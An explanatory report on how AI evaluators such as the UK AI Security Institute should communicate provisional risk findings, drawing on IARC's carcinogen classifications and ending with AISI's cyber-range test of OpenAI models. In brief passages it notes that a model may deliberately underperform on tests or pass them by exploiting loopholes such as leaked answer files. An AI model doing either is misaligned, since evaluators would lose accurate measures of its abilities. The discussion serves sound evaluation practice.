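# How public evaluators should communicate preliminary and uncertain AI risk findings

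## Why evaluators publish before they are sure

A public evaluator is a government institute or independent body that tests AI systems and publishes the results. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as taking actions that nobody requested. They release many results as provisional findings, while they still expect further data, checks or analysis that could change them. They publish this early because companies release new models every few months, and governments have to decide what to do about the models already in use.

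### Who the evaluators are

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time), according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The British government announced the institute in November 2023. It explained in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality and that only governments could run tests that touch on national security, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The institute now has over a hundred technical experts, according to AI minister Kanishka Narayan in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, according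 to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

The AI Security Institute describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, so ministers and officials are its first readers. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AI companies also use the institute's results to strengthen their safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with it to monitor threats.

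The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models depends on other people's goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had checked them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). When access resumed in October, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan reported. In a parliamentary exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, and the minister pointed to rules that apply to AI where people use it.

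The American counterpart is part of NIST, the standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Some experts call that term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Under the mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National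 Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release. The mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Readers of the centre's reports on foreign models should know this, although it does not make the measurements wrong.

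Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. The network works mainly on testing methods. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agree that non-specialists should be able to understand a report's headline findings, and that evaluators should spell out their uncertainties when they use a result to support a claim about the real world.

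METR, an independent non-profit organisation in California, does similar work outside government. It tests the leading companies' models, reviews their safety claims and publishes estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete. Like the British and American institutes, it sees unreleased models only when their makers agree. Because all three bodies work by agreement, they exert influence mainly by publishing. They have little to rely on besides the wording of their findings, whereas a regulator can enforce even a badly worded notice.

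### Why the findings are provisional

Test findings can soon stop covering a developer's newest model. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By NIST's dates, Z.ai released that model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. The centre's findings remained true of GLM-5.2, but anyone who wanted to know about Z.ai's newest product needed another test. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, told reporters that "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments kept her up at night (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

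Evaluators also have little time to test a model between the day a company gives it to them and the day it goes on sale, and the company sets both dates. An evaluator that finds something odd in the last week can publish it with a caveat or hold it until the model is already in use.

A deeper difficulty is that a test result depends on both the model and the setup used to test it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an older example from a test called CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is the software around a model that supplies it with tools and lets it work in steps. Without any retraining, the success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and to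 100% with several attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. If a model breaks into a network, evaluators know it can do so. If it fails, it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a better tool or further training, or it might even have underperformed on purpose. So the value of a finding such as "we found no ability to do X" depends on how hard the evaluator searched for that ability.

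The argument needs two qualifications. First, failure to find an ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Barnett and Thiergart allow that this evidence could be strong where the worry is human misuse, if the testers have better tools and fuller access than any attacker, because an attacker then probably couldn't extract an ability that the testers missed. They think current tests fall well short of that condition. Second, a passed test is less conclusive than they suggest, because a model sometimes passes by exploiting a loophole in the test. The US centre has published a research note on this problem, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations".

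### Hazard, exposure and risk

Suppose a model, with its safeguards switched off, can write a working attack on an outdated version of some web-server software. That ability is a hazard, meaning something that can cause harm under some conditions, however likely those conditions are. Exposure is how much, how often and under what conditions people or systems encounter the hazard. Here it depends on how many organisations still run the old version and how many attackers can access the model without its safeguards. Risk is the probability and severity of harm, given the hazard and the actual exposure.

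A model's ability, exposure and risk don't always change together. If 40,000 organisations run the flawed version on the day of the test and 400 run it a month later, exposure has fallen a hundredfold and the risk has fallen with it, though the model is as able as before. Exposure can also rise without any new ability, as when a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which anyone can then copy and alter.

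Most AI evaluations measure hazard. To estimate risk, an evaluator also needs what the international network calls a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. The AI Security Institute reports that the network's members and the companies they consulted had not yet settled whether evaluations should include one. Other fields have the same difficulty. The best-known classification of cancer-causing agents, for instance, ranks the evidence for a hazard and leaves others to estimate the size of the risk.

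### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable someone judges an outcome to be, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. A tester who has run a model five hundred times and a tester with a hunch may both put the chance of some failure at 30%, but the first tester's estimate deserves much more confidence.

Ordinary language blurs the likelihood of an outcome with the strength of the evidence for it, as a recent official warning shows. In late November 2026, the UK institute's directors briefed the prime minister in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by de Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee: "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times carried the passage in *Britain's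 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). "Highly uncertain" might mean that the directors put the chance near one half, or that they think the outcome probable but consider their evidence thin. "Could" gives no likelihood. A minister choosing between an emergency law and a research programme would want to know which reading is right.

Another, clearer line of the letter states that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This describes the state of the evidence, and the techniques could still turn out to work. Such qualifications are easily lost before they reach the public. Burnham quoted the words "highly uncertain" to the committee, but they do not appear in his office's press release of the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), where he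 says that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Climate scientists have developed separate scales for likelihood and confidence to prevent this kind of confusion, but the letter's key sentence, as Burnham read it out, uses neither scale.

### Sampling error and the wrong test

Some uncertainty can be quantified. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide for the international network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Another hundred questions of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval shows how far an estimate could move through sampling alone, and here the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the test were repeated many times with new questions of that kind, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain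 the model's true success rate.

The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.038 for a score of 0.83 on 100 questions. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 76% to 90%. The Wilson method, which corrects for skew in scores near 0% or 100%, reproduces the Canadian figures.

The guide uses the example to warn against ranking models on small gaps. If a second model scores 87, the two intervals overlap and the data may give no reason to call it better. Overlap is only a rough test, since intervals can overlap a little when a real difference exists. Here, a direct calculation supports this warning. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the 4-point gap is about −6 to +14, which includes zero.

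With 830 correct out of 1,000, the interval for the first model would shrink to between 81% and 85%. But adding questions can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If the questions ask for facts about hacking and the evaluator reports on the ability to hack, a larger sample only gives a more precise measure of factual knowledge. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada treats this as a separate issue called construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it claims to measure. It adds external validity, which is whether the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. More questions also can't fix a consistent scoring error. When a second AI model counts how often the first refuses a dangerous request, it may misclassify a certain kind of answer every time, and only human spot checks will expose the error.

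GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% is an example of these problems. An interval around the 5% would have shown how much the score might vary across similar tasks with the same poor scaffolding, but not what the model could score with better scaffolding. An evaluator who reports an interval without describing the setup therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

### Whether to warn or wait

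An evaluator with a worrying but unsettled result can raise a false alarm or give false reassurance about a real danger. Silence can falsely reassure people as easily as a statement that the system is safe. More testing makes both mistakes less likely, but a real danger can cause harm while the testing continues.

Decision theory offers a simple rule, which meteorologists know as the cost-loss model. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that an early warning would avert if it is, and C the cost of warning. Staying silent carries an expected loss of p × L. Warning costs C whether or not the danger is real. So the evaluator should warn when

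p × L > C,

or, put another way, when p is greater than C/L.

In an invented example, a model breaks into a copy of the software that hospitals use to share scans in two runs out of fifty. The evaluator puts the chance that an attacker could repeat this outside the laboratory at 10%. If an attacker could, an early warning would avert £50 million of damage. The warning would cost £2 million in emergency repairs and staff time. The expected saving, p × L, is £5 million, more than twice the cost, so the evaluator should warn. The same would be true at any probability above the break-even point of 4%.

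If an evaluator follows this rule, on average nine out of ten such warnings will be false alarms. The policy is still a good one, because the ten together cost £20 million and avert £50 million of damage, but the false alarms could bring embarrassing news coverage. The rule can also favour waiting. If two more weeks of tests would settle the matter, and only £5 million of the damage would fall within those weeks, then L, the loss that speaking early would avert, is £5 million. The expected gain drops to £500,000, which is less than the £2 million cost of a warning, so the evaluator does better to finish the tests.

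The rule leaves out how a false alarm affects later warnings. Suppose each false alarm leads a tenth of the hospitals to ignore the next ten warnings. If each of those warnings has a net value of £3 million (£5 million of expected benefit less £2 million of cost), a false alarm loses £3 million of future value. At a 90% chance of a false alarm, that adds £2.7 million to the expected cost of issuing a warning, bringing it to £4.7 million and leaving a net benefit of only £0.3 million. Nobody knows the true figure for AI warnings, and silence also does harm if the public later learns that the evaluator knew. But the calculation shows why labelling matters, because hospitals that read "one chance in ten" have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens than hospitals that read "hackers can now enter your systems".

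The rule also treats p as known. If the evidence is so thin that p could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the range includes the break-even point of 4%, so the formula can't determine whether to warn. The evaluator can at least publish the range. The public bears most of L, but the evaluator may bear part of C because it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose products it criticises. It could therefore overestimate C without noticing.

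A warning can also be dangerous if it contains an information hazard, meaning a true detail whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as the exact steps by which the model entered the hospital software. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends openness by default but would withhold dangerous test questions and the methods that testers use to defeat a model's safeguards. It suggests instead describing how the evaluator built and checked the test, with harmless made-up examples where possible. This protects the public but makes the finding harder for outsiders to verify.

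A warning also doesn't have to go to everyone at once. The Canadian guide distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to repair it. In the hospital case, the evaluator could tell the software's maker first and the public after the repair, which keeps most of the benefit without giving attackers a plan. The UK institute's letter also went to a small audience first. It briefed the prime minister, who then asked the institute to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The drawback is that a first reader with that much authority also has a large say in whether and when anyone else reads the warning.

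### Three questions for each case

Three questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow, which run from cancer classification to a withdrawn claim about ransomware.

A publisher's label for its certainty should be read for the type of statement as well as for likelihood and confidence. A forecast states what someone expects to happen. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, without claiming that they will hold. A signal is an early sign of a possible harm whose suspected cause has not yet been confirmed. Readers often mistake a scenario for a forecast, or a signal for a confirmed finding.

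*Did the publisher keep hazard and risk apart?* A report can separate them in its technical pages but confuse them in its headline, which more people read.

A revision is an expected change to a published figure as data or methods improve, such as raising a model's score because better scaffolding has become available. A correction repairs an error while the main finding stands. An evaluator owes its readers a correction if it miscounted three runs out of fifty and the conclusion survives. A retraction is a public statement that nobody should rely on a finding any longer. The evaluator owes its readers a retraction if the conclusion rested on a test in which the model found the answers in a file that the testers left on the machine.

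## Carcinogen classification: naming a hazard without measuring the risk

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which runs the best-known classification of cancer-causing agents. Soon after its founding in 1965, it began receiving requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. Since the 1970s it has answered them with the IARC Monographs, in which groups of scientists judge whether an agent can cause cancer. An agent can be a chemical, a virus, a food or a working condition such as night shifts.

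IARC (2019) sets out its rules in the Preamble to the Monographs. The Monographs deal only with hazards, as most AI capability tests do. IARC nevertheless called the series an evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, when it changed this to "carcinogenic hazards". By then it had been through public disputes over meat and weedkiller in which many people mistook hazards for risks.

### How a working group reaches a classification

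For each volume, IARC selects a working group of outside scientists based on their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It publishes their names and declared interests about two months before the meeting. The group meets for about eight days and tries to reach a consensus. Experts with a conflict of interest may attend as "invited specialists", and companies may send scientists as observers, but neither takes part in the evaluation.

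The group grades three streams of evidence separately. In studies of cancer in humans, evidence is "sufficient" if the group has ruled out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. (Confounding occurs when another factor that accompanies the exposure, such as smoking, is the real cause.) Evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but one of those explanations could still account for the findings. For animal experiments, "sufficient" evidence usually requires malignant tumours in two species or in two independent studies. The third stream is mechanistic evidence, which concerns how the agent acts in the body, such as whether it damages DNA.

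The group then combines the three grades into one classification.

| Group | IARC's wording | Usual basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people | Tobacco smoking, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. One must involve people or human cells | Red meat, glyphosate, night shift work |
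| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those | Aspartame, radiation from mobile phones |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of the above | Coffee, since 2016 |

Most classifications follow from the table, though there are some special routes, such as one for an agent that closely resembles a known carcinogen. When a working group assessed the sweetener aspartame in 2023, it found limited evidence in humans, in animals and on mechanisms. Limited evidence counts towards a classification only when it comes from humans, so aspartame went into Group 2B. If the animal evidence had been sufficient, aspartame would have gone into Group 2A, even though diet cola would have been no more dangerous.

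### What the groups rank

IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance" and only mark different strengths of evidence. It adds that "strong" mechanistic evidence has nothing to do with potency (how much cancer a given dose causes). An agent's group therefore shows how confident IARC is that the agent is a cancer hazard. The wording is unfortunate because "probably" describes likelihood in ordinary English.

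An agent with strong evidence against it can be far less dangerous than one with weak evidence against it. Suppose very large studies prove that agent A raises the rate of a rare cancer from 10 cases per million people to 11, while two weak studies suggest that agent B doubles the rate of a common cancer from 5 cases per 100 people to 10. Agent A belongs in Group 1 and agent B in Group 2B. Yet if the studies of agent B are right, it causes 50,000 extra cases per million people, while agent A causes one.

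### Processed meat and the comparison with smoking

In October 2015, an IARC working group of 22 experts from ten countries classified processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1. It put red meat in Group 2A, based on limited evidence in humans and strong mechanistic evidence, according to IARC's press release, reproduced in UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015). The release also reported that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, about two rashers of bacon, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues, 2015), a summary in *The Lancet Oncology*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 28% for this estimate.

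A percentage increase means little without the figure it increases. In Britain roughly 6 people in 100 get bowel cancer at some point in their lives. Raising 6 by 18% gives

6 × 1.18 ≈ 7.1.

If 100 people ate 50 grams of processed meat every day, about seven would get bowel cancer instead of six. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 1.7 extra cases per 100 people. If the effect is proportional to the dose, eating 50 grams once a week would lead to about one extra case per 650 people. These figures are approximate, partly because the baseline of six already includes many people who eat processed meat.

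Smoking is in the same group as processed meat. Around 15 in 100 lifelong smokers develop lung cancer, compared with about 1 in 100 people who never smoke. That is about 14 extra cases per 100 people, and smoking causes many other cancers too. In a public Q&A, IARC cited estimates that diets high in processed meat lead to about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, and tobacco to about a million.

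Newspapers nevertheless put processed meat and smoking side by side. The trade publication FoodBev quoted the headline "processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes – WHO" and said such headlines misrepresented IARC's conclusions. The headline is accurate about the strength of the evidence, but few readers would take it that way. WHO had to issue a clarification within days. Cancer Research UK (2015) supported the classification, and its epidemiologist Tim Key said people didn't need to stop eating red and processed meat, though those who ate a lot might think about cutting down.

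IARC deserves part of the blame. Its release said that the risk to an individual was small, but it gave the 18% without a baseline, so readers could not do the calculation above. IARC could have learned from the coverage in 2011, when it put the radiation from mobile phones in Group 2B and newspapers explained the group by naming other agents in it. The statistics website Understanding Uncertainty pointed out that a newspaper could make phones sound dangerous by mentioning DDT and exhaust fumes, or harmless by mentioning coffee and talcum powder. Both comparisons were correct, but neither showed how dangerous phones were.

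### Glyphosate: when two agencies disagree

In March 2015 an IARC working group put glyphosate, the active ingredient of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. It found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system) in humans, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on pesticides, concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans".

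The common explanation for this gap, that IARC assesses hazards and regulators assess risks, fits the position of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) but not EFSA's. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* (Lieb, 2026) describes the EPA's position that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer when people use it as directed. That position is about a level of exposure, so someone could accept both it and IARC's classification. EFSA and IARC did disagree, because EFSA's conclusion is about the hazard itself.

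IARC and EFSA disagreed partly because they reviewed different evidence. IARC's working groups use published studies and public government reports. EFSA also had unpublished studies that manufacturers must submit when they seek approval for a pesticide. EFSA assessed pure glyphosate, while IARC included studies of the weedkillers that farmers spray, which contain other chemicals. Some of the evidence of DNA damage came from those mixtures. To that extent, both agencies could be right, IARC about the mixtures and EFSA about pure glyphosate.

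The rest of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same experiments. In some mouse studies, tumours became more common as the dose rose, and IARC's group counted that trend as evidence. EFSA gave it little weight because no single dose group differed significantly from the untreated mice, and the tumour rates were within the range seen in untreated mice in other studies. EFSA also discounted tumours that appeared only at very high doses, which is the only point in their dispute that involves exposure. IARC called the evidence from human studies "limited", and EFSA called it "very limited".

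Later studies have not settled the matter. In 2018 the US Agricultural Health Study, which followed about 54,000 licensed pesticide users, reported no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues pooled that study with five others, looked only at the most heavily exposed people and estimated a 41% higher risk. About 2 in 100 Americans get the disease during their lives, so even this estimate would mean less than one extra case per 100 heavily exposed people. Public argument about whether glyphosate "causes cancer" has rarely included an estimate of how many extra cases to expect.

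### The Roundup lawsuits

IARC's classification set off litigation in the United States, according to the law firm Dechert. Cancer patients sued Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, mostly arguing that it should have warned them. The jury in such a case has to decide whether Roundup caused one person's cancer. IARC's classification supports only the general claim that glyphosate can cause cancer in humans, not how likely Roundup was to have caused that person's cancer.

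Lieb reports that plaintiffs have made about 200,000 claims, but only about two dozen have reached juries, with mixed results. One jury in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion. According to OFI Magazine, about 132,000 claims against Bayer had been settled or classed as ineligible by October 2025, and about 65,000 remained open.

In February 2026, Bayer's *Monsanto announces Roundup™ class settlement agreement to resolve current and future claims* (2026) set out a plan to pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. On 25 June the Supreme Court ruled 7–2, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, that people can't use state law to demand a cancer warning on a pesticide if the EPA has approved its label without one. In October a Missouri jury sided with Bayer in a case about other alleged faults. On 20 November a Missouri judge approved the settlement, under which average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000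 depending on the patient's age, illness and use of the product. Opponents may still appeal.

The Supreme Court decided who controls the wording of a label without resolving whether glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer still denies that Roundup does, although it has removed glyphosate from the versions it sells to American households. The politics also remain unsettled. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that President Trump ordered support for producing glyphosate weedkillers in February, against the wishes of campaigners in the "Make America Healthy Again" movement.

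### Aspartame: publishing the hazard with the dose

In 2023 IARC reviewed aspartame at about the same time as the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. JECFA assesses risk, and since 1981 it had considered aspartame safe within a daily limit. In March a Japanese health official wrote to WHO asking that the two bodies coordinate and publish on the same day to avoid confusing the public.

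*Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, published by IARC and JECFA on 14 July 2023, gave both results in its opening paragraph. IARC had put aspartame in Group 2B, and JECFA had kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The release then converted this limit into cans of diet drink. For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day. If a can contains 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food.

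The plan had already partly failed, because two weeks earlier someone had leaked IARC's half of the news to Reuters, whose story appears in KSL's *Aspartame to be declared a possible carcinogen by WHO's cancer research agency*. The reporters explained that IARC doesn't consider how much of a product people can safely consume, and they described JECFA's existing limit. But they also wrote that a 60-kilogram adult would have to drink 12 to 36 cans a day "to be at risk". An acceptable daily intake includes a wide safety margin, so it isn't the point where harm begins. Other outlets quickly followed. Morris and Pringle (2023), in *World Health Organization to declare aspartame, the sweetener in Diet Coke*, wrote that the move could shake the food and drink industry "to its core". The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2023), in *What's up with aspartame?*, reported that journalists had deluged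 her with interview requests about reports that hadn't been published yet.

Headlines on the day of the release still varied. The trade magazine New Food ran *Aspartame "possibly carcinogenic to humans", confirms WHO* (2023), while another, Food Manufacture, ran *WHO says no change to aspartame guidance following cancer concerns* (2023). *Aspartame Hazard And Risk Assessment Results Released*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, praised the joint statement as a model for other agencies.

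The joint release probably helped, though nobody ran a comparison that could prove it. In 2015, readers had to find a baseline and do some arithmetic to learn what the meat classification meant for their diet. The 2023 release gave the answer as a number of cans, in the second half of its first page. Editors could still choose either half for the headline, and the hazard finding had already circulated alone for two weeks. IARC had finalised its classification in June but kept it confidential until July, which left time for it to leak.

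### Coffee: how a label comes down

IARC put coffee in Group 2B in 1991 because some studies had found more bladder cancer among coffee drinkers. In June 2016 a new working group reviewed more than 1,000 studies and moved coffee to Group 3. Smoking causes bladder cancer, and many heavy coffee drinkers also smoke. Larger studies that took better account of smoking showed no consistent link with coffee. The group also found evidence suggesting that coffee does not cause several other cancers, including breast and prostate cancer.

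IARC revised the classification because the data had improved, not because it had made an error. "Limited" evidence in 1991 meant that confounding might explain the association, and this turned out to be the likely explanation. But the original classification had stayed in place for 25 years. IARC's classifications do not expire. An advisory group meets about every five years to recommend agents for review, and an agent can wait a long time to be reviewed.

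Even then, IARC had not declared coffee safe. It says that Group 3 "is not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety", and often means that the research has large gaps. IARC's *Preamble* (2006), in force at the time, also included a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but IARC only ever placed one agent in it, caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. IARC abolished Group 4 in 2019. A working group may now add a sentence describing an agent as well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity if it has evidence of no effect in both humans and animals, or in animals together with strongly negative mechanistic results.

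Such a high bar is reasonable because no study can exclude a very small risk. But it gives readers a lopsided scheme, which has three grades of suspicion but puts an agent that scientists have studied for decades without finding harm in the same group as one they have hardly studied.

### What lay readers understand

Experiments suggest that many readers miss the distinction between hazard and risk even when a text tries to make it. Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2020), in *Framing effects in risk communication messages*, gave people short texts about mobile phones that presented the findings either as a hazard identification or as a completed risk assessment. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for EFSA, most participants took the text for a risk assessment whichever version they had read. The report suggests that the hazard version may have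 misled people because it often used the word "risk". It also suggests that people may assume anything able to cause harm is a risk to them, whatever the exposure.

The choice of which results to highlight also matters. IARC based its 2011 classification of mobile phones partly on the Interphone study, in which people who had spent more than 1,640 hours on the phone had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a brain cancer. No other group of users had a raised risk, and in the second-heaviest group the risk was 29% lower. IARC highlighted the 40% increase in its press release. In *Effects of selective outcome reporting on risk perception*, Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of that choice on 597 Australians. Half saw only the result for the heaviest users, and half saw the results for all users.

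Compared with participants who saw the full results, those who saw the single result thought heavy phone use was more dangerous and were more confident that all phone users were at risk. They also trusted the information more, scoring it 3.35 out of 5 compared with 2.94. The differences were small. Some of the gap in trust may come from the extra work, since participants with the full results had to answer questions about nine categories of user before they could continue. Still, a publisher can't assume that readers will trust a more complete report more.

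Explanation seems to help somewhat. For *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, Freudenstein and colleagues (2023) divided 629 people into three groups. One group read an extract from IARC's release that implied that every source of radio-frequency fields might cause cancer, and another read the same extract with a note that the assessment concerned only mobile phones. The broader wording made people more worried about all sources. Wiedemann and Croft (2024) have since reviewed such experiments for ways IARC could improve, in *How to improve IARC's RF‐EMF cancer hazard communication*. This evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers and one topic, so it may not apply to food or pesticides, about which people already have habits and opinions.

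### Should anyone publish a hazard alone?

IARC's main defence is that risk depends on facts it often doesn't have. In many populations nobody has measured exposure, which varies between countries and over time. The finding that asbestos can cause cancer still holds after a country's shipyards close and an estimate of the risk in them goes out of date. Low exposure can also matter if it is widespread. An agent that gives cancer to one extra person in 100,000 causes 5,000 cases if 500 million people encounter it. IARC regards its findings as a first step that should lead to some protective action or to a risk assessment. It makes no recommendations about regulation, which keeps its scientists out of arguments about what a ban would cost.

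Critics reply that the label often has its effect before anyone estimates the risk. California added glyphosate to its list of carcinogens in 2017 because IARC had classified it, without first estimating the risk to Californians. Federal courts later blocked the warning that the listing would have required. The International Sweeteners Association complained that Group 2B ignores intake and puts aspartame in the same category as kimchi and other pickled vegetables, as Ingredients Network reported. Group 1 combines even more dissimilar hazards, including bacon and mustard gas.

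Many of the people who make these arguments have money at stake. The sweetener association's members include Mars Wrigley and a Coca-Cola unit, and the North American Meat Institute sent an observer to the 2015 meeting on meat. In late 2025 a toxicology journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found Roundup safe, because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped to write it. People on the other side have money at stake too. The Roundup settlement sets aside $600 million for lawyers, and an invited specialist at IARC's glyphosate meeting later worked as a paid consultant for law firms suing Monsanto. Under IARC's rules, invited specialists take no part in the evaluation. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they don't show which side is right. For example, the sweetener makers' point that the groups ignore dose also appears in IARC's own Preamble.

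The critics have a better case against the way IARC publishes its findings than against the classification itself. Scientists need a way to record that an agent can cause cancer before anyone knows how much cancer it causes. But after the coverage of mobile phones in 2011, IARC could predict how the public would read "carcinogenic" on its own, and for meat it already had the numbers that would have prevented much of the confusion. A publisher can put a risk estimate beside the label, as IARC and JECFA did for aspartame, or say in the same sentence that no estimate exists. Doing this for glyphosate would have made clear to gardeners that "probably carcinogenic" was not an estimate of their own chance of getting lymphoma, though IARC and EFSA would still have disagreed about the hazard itself.

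## The UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, without human help, had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. Like IARC's groups, this finding described a hazard. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, published its own judgement of the risk on the same day, along with advice on how to respond.

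### What the institute tested

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. The model must plan, carry out a long series of steps and recover when one fails. Evaluators used to rely on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player typically breaks into one system to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute moved from these puzzles to its own ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple for advanced models and poor at representing defenders who monitor a network.

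The newest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it did not do so in this one. It gave each model one goal, to take administrative control of the computers in the company's research division, and no instructions on how to do it.

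AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

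The institute also noted that the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the second ability.

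### What each condition limits

The institute tested the models in conditions that differ from those a real attacker would face. Some of these differences limit what readers can conclude about the models' abilities (the hazard), while others limit only what they can conclude about the chance of harm (the risk).

| Condition | Effect on the hazard claim | Effect on the risk claim | Where the institute states it |
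|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | None | Large | In the blog's introduction, directly after the results, and in the technical paper |
| No active defenders | Leaves the ability to avoid detection untested | Large for organisations that monitor their networks, small for others | Further down the blog, and in the paper |
| Setup error that gave internal access | Leaves the ability to get in from outside untested | Moderate, since attackers can get inside by other means | Further down the blog, and in the paper |

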